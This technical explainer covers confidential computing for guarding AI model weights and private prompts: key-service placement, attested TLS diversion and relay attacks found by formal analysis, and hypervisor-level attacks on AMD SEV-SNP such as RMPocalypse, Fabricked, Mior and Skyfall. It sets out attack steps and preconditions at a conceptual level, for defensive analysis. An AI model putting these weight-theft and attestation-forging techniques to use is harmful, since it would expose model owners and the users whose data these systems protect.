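### Where the key service sits

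Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service.

| Location | Who could misuse the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | The provider, or anyone able to edit the key's access policy | Protecting the policy from stolen accounts |
| Model owner's own machine | Anyone who breaks into that machine | Storing keys safely and checking reports correctly |
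| Inside the TEE | Anyone who breaks the TEE or the program in it | Keeping the key when the TEE restarts |

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient. On AWS, the owner can write a policy that allows decryption only for a program with certain measurements, and AWS publishes a sample. When a request includes an attestation report, AWS encrypts its reply to the public key in the report, so step 4 is built in.

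However, administrators can change the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's AWS administrator account. The attacker can find the encrypted weights in storage and identify the key that protects them. The policy allows only the approved loader to decrypt, but the administrator account has permission to edit the policy, so the attacker adds a rule that allows the stolen account to decrypt as well. The attacker can then decrypt all the weights outside the TEE without breaking the TEE or forging an attestation report, even if the loader isn't running.

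If a model owner creates a key without writing a policy, AWS by default gives the owner's whole account full access to the key, including the right to decrypt. AWS recommends narrower permissions. The provider also runs the key service and could bypass even a carefully written policy, so a model owner who adopted a TEE to avoid trusting the provider still has to trust it.

Microsoft's cloud lets a customer make a key's release policy immutable, after which nobody can change it, according to Microsoft's command reference *az keyvault key*. Policies are mutable by default. An immutable policy would have blocked the edit in the AWS example, although the owner would still have to trust Microsoft to enforce it. The owner also cannot remove an approved loader from an immutable policy. If that loader turns out to have a security hole, the owner would have to retire the key, because an attacker could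 otherwise run the old loader to get the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights, though logs alone may reveal a theft only after the attacker has the weights. For especially risky models, the two companies suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This should be practical because the loader needs the decryption key only at startup and can then answer prompts without contacting the key service.

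If the key service runs on the model owner's machine, a stolen cloud account no longer gives access to the service's policy. An attacker who broke into the owner's machine might still edit the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they say this setup eliminates that risk. The owner also has to build a secure key service, protect its connection to the TEE over an outside network, and write the code that checks attestation reports. A mistake in that code could release the key to a malicious program.

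The third option is to generate the wrapping key inside the TEE and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. However, some TEEs based on virtual machines have no persistent storage of their own, so the key would disappear when the TEE shut down. One workaround is to keep a TEE running continuously and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but this makes the system harder to engineer.

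*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) spreads the key service over several TEEs. In the simpler version, each TEE holds a full copy of the root key and shares it with a new TEE only after checking the new TEE's attestation report. The key survives as long as one TEE keeps running, but an attacker who breaks into any of them gets the key.

Their other version uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits the key so that no single TEE holds it. To let any two TEEs recover the key together, the system draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each TEE a different point elsewhere on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require t TEEs, the system uses a curve of degree t − 1 instead. An attacker then has to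 break into t TEEs, which is easier if they all use the same processor and share its flaws.

Nvidia's on-premises architecture instead puts the key service, which holds the model owner's keys and release policy, at the customer's site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model owner hosts the key service, and only software policies protect it, that party is technically able to decrypt the weights. Nvidia assigns the service to a "key-release authority" that does not administer the host by default, but the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. A model owner who accepts this arrangement therefore needs good reason to believe that the authority is independent of the customer.

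A key service cannot protect an unencrypted copy of the weights, and the owner usually has one after ordinary training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE from the start.

### What the loader contains and who checks it

Since the host can read any program it loads into a TEE, the loader must not contain keys or a description of a secret model architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want a generic loader that receives the architecture in encrypted form along with the weights. The same loader can then load many models and should rarely need to change, so there are fewer new measurements to approve. Its developers can also publish the source code without revealing anything about the model.

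The model owner, the data owner and the service provider all have reason to read the loader's source code, because the loader handles their secrets and has a connection to the outside world. Publishing the source lets all three check what it does. If the model owner and the service provider shared it only with each other, the data owner would have to trust their account of it.

A reproducible build then ties the source to the running program. If s is the audited source, B is the build process and H is the hash function, the data owner can compute

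m = H(B(s))

and compare m with the measurement in the attestation report. If they match, the TEE has loaded the program that the auditors read. Even a timestamp added by a build tool is enough to change the hash. For a typical cloud TEE, the build has three stages: compiling the program, packing it into a container image, and converting that into an image for the TEE. All three have to be reproducible. Where that is not possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or using a program that a third party has built and vouched for.

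However, if a library in the loader has a security hole, everyone who builds the loader will reproduce the hole. The same could happen if they all used the same compromised compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image and adding only what the loader needs. They also cite a 2016 conference talk about SGX build tools that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

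*OpenPcc* (2026) compares six designs for confidential inference and finds that none offers a complete service that an outsider can rebuild and verify. Three are academic prototypes with reproducible builds, but each covers only part of a service. Apple publishes its server software for inspection but only some of the source code, while Google and Anthropic publish neither. Anthropic had released only a high-level design, so there was less to inspect.

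Nvidia expects the parties to agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, and reserves full source review or reproducible builds for cases that need high assurance. This approach is more reasonable on a customer's own premises than in a rented data centre. A hospital that runs the model in its own building can block the virtual machine from sending prompts to the internet, whatever code it runs. A clinic that rents a server can't control the network this way, so it depends more on knowing what the program does.

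### Native and bridged accelerators

After decrypting the weights, the loader must transfer them to the accelerator. In what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the native approach, the accelerator has its own TEE, as Nvidia's recent GPUs do. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that these GPUs' protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so the key service does not release k directly to them.

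The bridged approach extends the CPU's TEE to an accelerator that lacks confidential computing features or whose features the operator does not use. For example, the hardware can allow only processor cores assigned to the TEE to access the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the approach as "not airtight" because the link between the CPU and the accelerator is unencrypted. The accelerator also still needs some protections, such as isolated memory and disabled debugging tools.

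The other way is to treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, including the accelerator attached to it. The guest operating system then becomes part of the trusted computing base, as in any confidential virtual machine. Amazon has offered attestation for whole virtual machines since September 2025, according to AWS (2025). AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machines with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips among those that support it. The customer builds a machine image with a known measurement, and the key service can limit decryption to machines with that measurement. As with Nitro Enclaves, the customer still has to trust Amazon's hypervisor.

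Anthropic has been working on a bridged design with a much smaller trusted program. Its post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the design paper, describes a loader that runs in its own virtual machine and appears to the rest of the inference server as a "virtual accelerator". The server sends the loader encrypted data and requests to run calculations, and the loader returns encrypted results. Most of the inference software therefore stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk.

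Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* instead places the entire model server inside the confidential virtual machine. Nvidia requires any component that can access plaintext weights, prompts or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary. Anthropic's design applies the same rule to the weights and lets fewer components access them, but the design also requires Anthropic to trust more of the platform. When Anthropic wrote the post, the features for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not well established, so it planned to rely on its cloud providers for the security of the hypervisor and the physical data centre.

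Two other parts of Anthropic's system must be trusted. One is a separate server that decrypts each prompt, turns it into tokens, and encrypts them before passing them on. The other is an internal build server, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code before it signs a program. The virtual accelerator runs only programs signed by this server. Someone who took over the build server might be able to sign a program that leaks the weights, and the loader's measurement would stay the same. Anthropic described the system as early research and did not commit to offering it as a product.

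### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic risks, which come from the hardware and platform, and introduced risks, which come from how developers put the system together.

Theft of the key that signs attestation reports is a systemic risk. The thief can forge a report with the approved measurement and the thief's own public key. The key service will then encrypt k for the thief, even if the model owner has made no mistakes. Owners can watch for disclosed flaws and install patches quickly, but they depend on the manufacturer or cloud provider to fix them.

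WhatsApp's Private Inference uses TEEs to run AI on private messages. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed it and found that the system loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Someone who altered those files could change the program's settings without changing the attestation report. WhatsApp has since fixed the problem, which required no change to the chips.

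Pattern Labs and Anthropic also count where the key service runs and who can edit its policy as introduced risks. A model owner can therefore address the threat of a stolen administrator account by redesigning the system, without waiting for better hardware.

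## What formal analysis shows about attestation

A key service releases the decryption key for the weights based on an attestation report. A valid report proves that a genuine chip of a known type and firmware version loaded a program with a known measurement. It does not prove that the program is safe, or show where the machine is or who controls it.

Formal analysis uses software to check mathematically whether a protocol meets its stated goals. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led much of this work on attestation. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that customers of a public cloud must rely on the provider's claim about where a machine is located. A clinic that must keep its records in Germany therefore cannot use attestation to check that they stay there. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*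 describes a working group, formed after a talk in November 2024, that sought improvements to Intel's attestation. The group included people at Google, and its effort faded when several members moved on to other things.

The measurement may also cover firmware that the customer cannot inspect. When Sardar compared three clouds in July 2025, only AWS had open-source virtual machine firmware that outsiders could rebuild. Microsoft did not let customers fetch the raw attestation evidence directly, so they had to trust Microsoft for part of the verification of its own cloud.

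### Attested TLS and the diversion attack

The clinic in the earlier example encrypted a single record with a key from the report. Most services need a lasting two-way connection, so they use attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

In ordinary TLS, a certificate authority vouches for the server's name. In attestation, the chip vouches for the server's program. Simplified, with ∥ joining two values, the two signed statements are

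certificate = sign(authority's key, hostname ∥ server's long-term public key)

evidence = sign(attestation key, m ∥ server's temporary public key)

The server's certificate contains a hostname, but the attestation evidence does not. Intel's RA-TLS protocol and an early draft for an internet standard both sent the evidence in place of the certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that the client then cannot tell which server it has reached.

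Suppose the clinic's computer, Clinic, needs to connect to Bonn, a rented server in Germany. An attacker controls Reno, a server of the same type in Nevada, and can redirect Clinic's network traffic.

1. Clinic opens a connection to Bonn and sends a new random number, n.
2. The attacker redirects the connection to Reno, which runs the same program as Bonn in a genuine TEE. The program's source is public, so Reno's copy has the same measurement.
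3. Reno creates its own temporary keys and returns a valid report containing n and its own public key.
4. Clinic checks the signature, the measurement, the firmware version and n. Every check passes, because nothing in the report should differ between Bonn and Reno.
5. Clinic sends the patient's record to Reno.

This is a diversion attack. If Reno's TEE is intact, the record has left Germany but the attacker still can't read it. If the attacker has already broken Reno's TEE, the record is exposed, even though Bonn is secure. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura conclude that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all such connections. A malicious cloud provider would not need to redirect traffic. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post on confidential computing, notes that the provider decides which machine runs each job and can send a targeted customer to the compromised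 one.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack, and proposes an endorsement that shows which organisation the machine belongs to. That would prevent diversion to an outsider's machine in Reno. However, the argument holds only if physical attacks are the only way secrets leak from a TEE, and in 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted SGX attestation keys with software alone. The clinic also couldn't use an endorsement of ownership to check which country the machine is in.

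Sardar, Moustafa and Aura used ProVerif, a program that takes a description of a protocol and a property it should have. ProVerif searches for a sequence of steps, across any number of connections, that violates the property. It assumes an attacker who can read, block, copy and alter every message on the network but cannot break the cryptography. Here the property is roughly that if Clinic completes a connection it believes is with Bonn, Bonn took part in that connection. The five steps above are a counterexample. A human reviewer could easily miss it, since each check works correctly on its own.

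The remedy in Sardar's 2025 slides is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the evidence to it. Reno lacks the long-term key that matches Bonn's certificate, so it cannot impersonate Bonn. But the certificate and the evidence must come from the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that both can be valid and still authenticate different endpoints.

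### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

In a relay attack, Bonn produces the report but the connection ends at Reno, whereas in a diversion both the report and the connection belong to Reno.

TLS creates fresh encryption keys for every connection through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server's temporary key only signs the opening messages (the handshake). Suppose the attacker has obtained Bonn's temporary private key. Reno performs the key exchange with Clinic, forwards Clinic's random number to Bonn, and gets back a genuine report. It passes the report to Clinic and signs the handshake with Bonn's stolen key. Clinic now has a valid report from Bonn, but its encrypted connection is to Reno.

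To prevent this, designers put a value in the report that should tie it to one connection. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven choices of this value in protocols that attest during the handshake. The property, slightly simplified, is

client accepts e on a connection with secret x, and server issues e on a connection with secret y ⇒ x = y,

where e is the report. In the relay attack, x is a secret that Clinic shares with Reno and y is a secret that Reno shares with Bonn, so the property fails.

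Sardar checked the property for three secrets that TLS derives one after another: the Diffie-Hellman shared secret, the key that protects the handshake, and the key that protects the application's data. The third matters most to the clinic because it encrypts the patient's record.

| Value in the report | Shared secret | Handshake key | Data key | Systems using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS random number | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meta's Private Processing, at first |
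| 2. Client's separate attestation random number | Fails | Fails | Fails | None named |
| 3. Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | Holds | Fails | Fails | None named |
| 4. Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails | None named |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 together | Holds | Fails | Fails | None named |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 together | Fails | Fails | Fails | Contrast, Cocos AI, the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype, Meta's updated specification |
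| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 together | Holds | Fails | Fails | A draft internet standard, since withdrawn |
| Sardar's proposed value | Holds | Holds | Fails | None named |

The clinic's exchange in the first section used method 6, with its random number n and the server's public key p.

Even Sardar's own proposal fails for the data key, apparently because of a circular dependency. TLS computes the data key from all the handshake messages up to the server's last one. To be tied to that key, a report sent in one of those messages would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. Sardar concludes more cautiously that tying a report to the data key "may not be possible" during the handshake without further assumptions.

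How serious this is depends on how the attacker gets the server's temporary key. Method 1 does not include the server's key, and *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) outlines an attack in which the attacker only has to forward the client's random number to a genuine server. Method 6 fails only if the temporary private key leaks. An attacker who can read all of Bonn's memory doesn't need a relay, because the patient records are in the same memory. The attack matters when the key leaks but the rest of the TEE stays secure, for example because another program generated the key and delivered it to the TEE, or because a bug in the server's code exposed it. The attacker can then impersonate Bonn from anywhere, and attestation doesn't detect it.

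### CVE-2026-33697 and the systems affected

The relay flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists it as affecting versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The severity rating in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) is based on an attacker with local access and an attack that is complex to carry out.

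*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline of the relay attack's disclosure and the vendors' responses. The researchers who found the attack first told a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged it in February 2026, and its technical response, *TLS and TEEs*, names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the consortium's prototype as also vulnerable. The consortium's project archived the prototype in July, and Edgeless published an advisory a week later. In September, Privasys, which had built the flawed method into its versions of two TLS libraries, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable at that point. Trail of Bits had missed the attack when it reviewed Meta's system. According to Sardar, that review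 did not use formal methods.

Closer examination also revealed ordinary programming errors. In August, Cocos AI published two advisories with a severity of 9.1. One concerned code for AMD machines that could accept an attestation report even when the field meant to tie the report to the connection was empty.

Some of the figures from Sardar and colleagues overstate the problem. They count 14 published records, but one is the European Union's copy of the original CVE and five cover the same flaw in different Privasys projects. The highest-scoring record concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which is a different problem. Sardar and colleagues also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because its severity score is higher than those of other published attacks. Two of the attacks in that comparison have no score, but only because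 the chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the flaw but objects to headlines that called the technology's core trust mechanism broken. Anjuna says the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the ProVerif results support the claim because they concern how a report is tied to a connection, which developers can change without new chips.

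### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar prefers to finish an ordinary TLS handshake, including the certificate, before attesting. The client then sends a request with a new random value. The server puts into its report a value computed from that request and the connection's own secrets, then signs its reply with the long-term key from its certificate. Reno could still sit between Clinic and Bonn with a separate connection to each, but the connections have different secrets, so Bonn's report would not match Clinic's connection.

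Sardar, who co-authored the draft that specifies this design, reports no known attacks on it. But the finders only "believe" that it ties the report to the data key, which is weaker than a proof. The application must also wait for attestation to finish before it sends any secrets, because the encrypted connection opens first.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group, SEAT, on attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires the group to work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the standard, and forbids changes to TLS's existing messages. That ban seems to rule out Sardar's improved method for attesting during the handshake, which modifies one of those messages.

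The group has not yet chosen a protocol. In November 2025, according to IETF's *SEAT*, an IETF area director told members that nothing was excluded. By March 2026, the chairs' IETF slides listed the initial proposal for attesting during the handshake as out of scope. Its successor, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), provides for attestation during the handshake and allows it again later. Sardar and colleagues say this protocol remains vulnerable to relay attacks because the value in its report does not include a shared secret. They also argue that if the later attestation stops relay attacks, the earlier one only adds complexity. Both teams posted new versions in September, but according to the IETF document list, the group has adopted only a description of use cases.

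### Old firmware and old enclaves

A report can be accurate and still come from a machine with a known flaw. AMD limits this problem by including the firmware version in the signing key. As Sardar and colleagues describe it, the firmware derives the key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version number:

K(v) = f(s, v)

Here s stands for the chip's secrets and K(v) for its signing key for version v. AMD's certificate for K(v) includes v, so someone who steals the key for an old version cannot use it to sign as a patched machine. This protection fails if the attacker gets s, which is enough to compute the key for every version, and the only remedy is for verifiers to reject that chip. *Move fast, make shit* says that Google found a way to steal a chip's secrets.

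When someone finds a flaw in the firmware, the manufacturer releases a fix with a higher version number and operators install it. But an attacker can leave a machine unpatched on purpose, and that machine stays trusted until verifiers raise the lowest version they accept. Verifiers have a reason to wait, because raising it also cuts off honest customers whose provider has not finished patching.

Van Schaik and colleagues exploited such a delay in 2022 to attack Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. They joined the network using a machine whose processor had a publicly known flaw. The machine still passed attestation and received the network's master key, which the researchers read by exploiting the flaw. They attributed the weakness to SGX's long update timelines and complicated manual updates.

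An attacker can also get the weights by running an old loader with a known security hole. A fully patched processor does not prevent this, because the old loader's signature is still valid. The key service will send the old loader the key if it accepts any program the owner has signed, or if it still has the old loader's measurement on its list.

To prevent this, the key service has to remove the old measurement or require a minimum program version. That may not be enough if the old loader ever saved an encrypted key to disk, because the host may also have kept that file, and the old loader can still decrypt it without contacting the key service. The owner then has to re-encrypt the weights with a new key and hope that nobody has used the old one.

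### What a proof takes for granted

A formal proof covers only the properties that someone thought to check. Sardar's first ProVerif model revealed diversion but not the relay attack. Sardar and colleagues found the relay attack after repairing the diversion flaw in the model and checking a new property. Their model covers only connections in which the server alone attests and authenticates.

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) contains a typical example of a successful proof. It presents Hacher, a system that runs small cloud functions in TEEs, and uses Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, to check its attestation protocol. The proof shows that if a user accepts a result, the trusted software computed it with the expected function and input. But the model treats outside components as black boxes and assumes a secure channel for the first key exchange between the user and the function's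 provider. If either assumption is wrong, the proof does not apply to the real system.

The attested TLS work makes similar assumptions about hardware. Sardar considers leaked attestation keys, but assumes that the chip measures programs correctly, that the client has the right values to compare against, and that nothing changes between the measurement and its use. Such a model does not cover the WhatsApp flaw in the previous section, where the system loaded configuration files after the measurement.

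Extending a formal model to cover more of the system can overturn its result. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* added the start-up phase to a model of TDX attestation. With the trusted computing base that Intel claims, the larger model violated integrity, freshness and secrecy. Earlier work could not have found these violations because it modelled only the attestation protocol.

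ProVerif also models a new secret key as a value that nobody can guess, but a real server needs good random numbers to make one. Sardar and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which an instruction could return values that were not random enough while signalling success. They do not claim that the flaw broke any attested TLS system. But if a program inside a TEE created its temporary key from such values, an attacker might be able to guess the private key and carry out the relay attack. The chip would still sign a valid report, because it copies in the program's public key without checking how the program made it.

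## Laboratory attacks that use software alone

The proofs in the previous section assume that the chip keeps the host out of protected memory and measures programs correctly. Researchers have broken both assumptions several times without touching the hardware, most often on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker usually starts with control of the hypervisor, which a cloud company always has.

### The Reverse Map Table

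SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, encrypted a virtual machine's memory but let the hypervisor choose which physical page each of the machine's addresses mapped to. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a program with one function that checks passwords and a dummy function that always returns 0, the code for success. The hypervisor cannot usefully alter either function because both are encrypted. But it can swap their pages, so that the program runs the dummy instead of the password check and accepts any password.

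SEV-SNP prevents the swap with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), the table of page owners mentioned earlier. Let r(h) be the guest page recorded in the table's entry for physical page h. The processor lets the virtual machine use physical page h as guest page g only if

r(h) = g.

Suppose the password function is guest page 1, stored in physical page 8, and the dummy is guest page 2, stored in physical page 9. Then r(8) = 1 and r(9) = 2. After the swap, guest page 1 maps to physical page 9, but r(9) is 2, so the processor blocks the access.

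The table needs 16 bytes for every 4,096-byte page, or 16 gigabytes on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. That is far too much to store inside the processor, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory and uses the table's own entries to protect it. These entries mark the table's pages as belonging to AMD's firmware, so the processor rejects direct writes to them from the hypervisor.

This protection works only once the table has its entries. While the server is starting SEV-SNP, AMD relies on the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor on the same chip, to guard that memory. The PSP fills in the table and also produces attestation reports.

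A mistake at this stage can let an attacker write to the entire table, because one entry governs the page where it is stored. An attacker who controls that entry can write to the whole page, use it to unlock the neighbouring pages, and continue through the rest of the table.

### RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Staleus

The PSP is supposed to set up two barriers while it fills in the table, one in the processor cores and one at the memory controller, which handles traffic to the memory modules. Schlüter and Shinde found that the barrier in the cores was missing. They had first suspected a different cause, based on AMD's documentation, and identified the real one through experiments that ruled out alternatives.

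Processor cores keep recent data in caches and may write it to memory later. A malicious hypervisor could therefore place a false table entry in a cache while the PSP was working. The memory controller initially blocked the entry from being written to memory, but the PSP removed this protection when it finished, and the false entry then overwrote the correct one.

Once they controlled the table, Schlüter and Shinde forged an attestation report, enabled debugging in a virtual machine where it was forbidden, injected code, and restored an old copy of a virtual machine's registers. The attacker needs control of only the hypervisor. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw a severity of 6.0 out of 10, which looks low for an attack that breaks all of SEV-SNP's main guarantees. Severity scores are generally lower when an attack requires administrator rights on the host, but SEV-SNP is meant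 to keep those administrators out.

AMD published its security bulletin in October 2025. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists the affected processors and firmware updates for the Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations of AMD's EPYC server chips.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) corrupted the table in a different way. AMD builds its server chips from several smaller pieces connected by an on-chip network called the Infinity Fabric. This network has one set of rules for routing requests to memory and another for routing them to devices such as network cards. The PSP sets the memory rules and locks them. The server's boot firmware, which SEV-SNP's threat model treats as untrusted, sets the device rules and then asks the PSP to lock those too.

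The researchers changed the boot firmware so that it never requested the lock. They also found that when the PSP sends data to memory, the network checks the device rules first. A false device rule let them send the PSP's table entries to an address with no device, and the network discarded them. SEV-SNP started normally, but the table in memory still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there.

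According to Tom's Hardware, Fabricked succeeded every time and did not need to run code inside the victim's virtual machine. AMD released firmware fixes in November and December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the version values that a customer can check in an attestation report. On the EPYC 9005, the newest affected server line, the SEV-SNP firmware version must be at least 5. This is the check on v in the clinic's exchange, and it lets a customer refuse a machine that still has the flaw.

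Fabricked requires control of the boot firmware, but *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) requires control of only the hypervisor. It exploits a setting that makes the PSP ignore the processor's caches. When the PSP then writes a security record to memory, a cache can later overwrite it with an older version. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the record that holds a virtual machine's measurement and debugging policy. They report a 100% success rate on two processors, and AMD accepted that the flaw was within SEV-SNP's threat model.

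### Mior

In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published *Mior*, another start-up attack that changes the Infinity Fabric's routing. Mior sends the PSP's data to a real device that the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked sent it to an address with no device behind it.

The team used a graphics card, which has its own memory and could therefore store the table entries and return them when read. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers believe the PSP reads the entries back after writing them to check that they are correct. The check passed, and SEV-SNP started without an error. However, part of the table in the server's main memory never received the correct entries, including the entry that protects the table itself.

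The hypervisor could now rewrite the table. In one test, the team switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine whose settings prohibited it, then used the PSP's debugging commands to read and change the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts across both test runs.

In another test, the team attacked attestation by copying the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The PSP then signed reports that described the malicious machine as the harmless one. In the clinic's exchange, m′ would equal m even though the server was running a different program. The signature would be genuine because the chip itself signs the false report, so the attacker would not need to steal the attestation key. A key service could then release the key for the weights to the malicious program.

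The debugging attack works even when the report is true. The clinic could connect to the right program and see every check pass. The host could then switch on debugging and read the patient's record from memory.

Mior needs more control of the server than Staleus does. The attacker must control both the hypervisor and the BIOS (the boot firmware), and the server must have a suitable device attached. For the tests, the researchers modified the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. They point out that the attack is within AMD's threat model, because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS. The company that owns the server can install a modified BIOS, but an intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor would still have to find a way to install one.

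The researchers ran Mior on a single EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but they could not test this because they had no machines of those generations with a BIOS they could change. The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

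| Attack | What the attacker controls | Processors tested | Reported result | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | EPYC 7313, 9124, 9135 | Flaw confirmed on all three | Bulletin in October 2025, with firmware updates |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | EPYC 9135 | 100% success | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124, 9135 | 100% success | Security advisory |
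| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and an attached device | EPYC 9135 | 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

### StackWarp and changes to a running program

An attacker can also interfere with a virtual machine after SEV-SNP has started correctly. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and the processor tracks its position there with a stack pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues show that a malicious host can shift this pointer while a confidential virtual machine is running. Without decrypting anything, the host can make the program read the wrong value from its stack or return to the wrong place in its code.

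According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers used StackWarp to get past password checks and to run code with the guest operating system's highest privileges. They also recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. RSA has a known weakness to such errors. An RSA key contains two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, software usually computes a signature s separately for each prime and combines the halves. If the half for q is wrong and the half for p is right, then

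gcd(sᵉ − M, N) = p,

where e is the public exponent, M is the encoded message and gcd is the greatest common divisor. Anyone who knows M can do this calculation and learn p, and dividing N by p gives q.

The flaw affects all of AMD's Zen generations from 1 to 5, according to *StackWarp*, an announcement from the researchers' institute, CISPA (Theobald, 2026). AMD released corrected microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, in July and October 2025. SecurityWeek considers real attacks unlikely because the attacker would typically need privileged control of the host. This is reassuring for customers worried about ordinary criminals, but less so for those who bought confidential computing because they distrust the cloud provider.

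### Skyfall and transient execution

A modern processor begins some instructions before determining whether the program will need them or has permission to run them. If it turns out that the program doesn't, the processor discards the results. The discarded work can still affect the caches or the timing of later instructions. A transient execution attack uses these effects to recover secrets, but it does not let the attacker change anything.

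Skyfall, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, exploits a shortcut in AMD's fastest cache. Data from a given address can sit in any of several slots in that cache. Checking every slot would waste effort, so the processor predicts the right one from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Suppose a secret is at address s, the attacker's own data is at address a, and the two addresses have the same hash:

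h(s) = h(a), although s ≠ a.

When the attacker reads address a, the processor may select the slot containing the secret and briefly compute with it. It then detects the mismatch and discards the result, but instruction timing can reveal information about the secret.

In July 2025, AMD disclosed a group of such flaws, called Transient Scheduler Attacks. Earlier attacks used hashes of the virtual addresses that ordinary software works with. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. The researchers combined this discovery with gaps in AMD's existing fixes.

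The hypervisor gets a secret into the cache by deliberately making a virtual machine fail to start. By the time the start fails, the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state, and it skips its usual cleanup. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way. To make the key easier to recover, they changed the guest's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the registers, which a real attacker could not do. They propose instead using SEV-Step, a known technique for advancing a virtual machine in very small steps, to stop it at the right moment.

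Skyfall reads far less data than Mior, which gives access to the victim's whole memory. But a small leak could be enough to expose model weights, because the key k that decrypts them is perhaps 32 bytes long and passes through the processor's registers while the loader uses it. A host that read k at that moment could decrypt the whole stored model elsewhere.

Researchers demonstrated Skyfall on AMD EPYC server processors. The attack requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. AMD lists a microcode update for Skyfall dated August 12, 2026, and plans to release platform firmware in November.

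Power consumption can also leak keys. PowerHooK uses transient execution to make the processor repeat parts of a victim's code, which amplifies faint differences in power use until they reveal bytes of an encryption key. The attack needs no probe because software can read the processor's power use through a built-in interface. AMD calls PowerHooK another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and says SEV-SNP has a supported configuration that addresses the power-reporting interface.

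### Ciphertext side channels and HyperTheft

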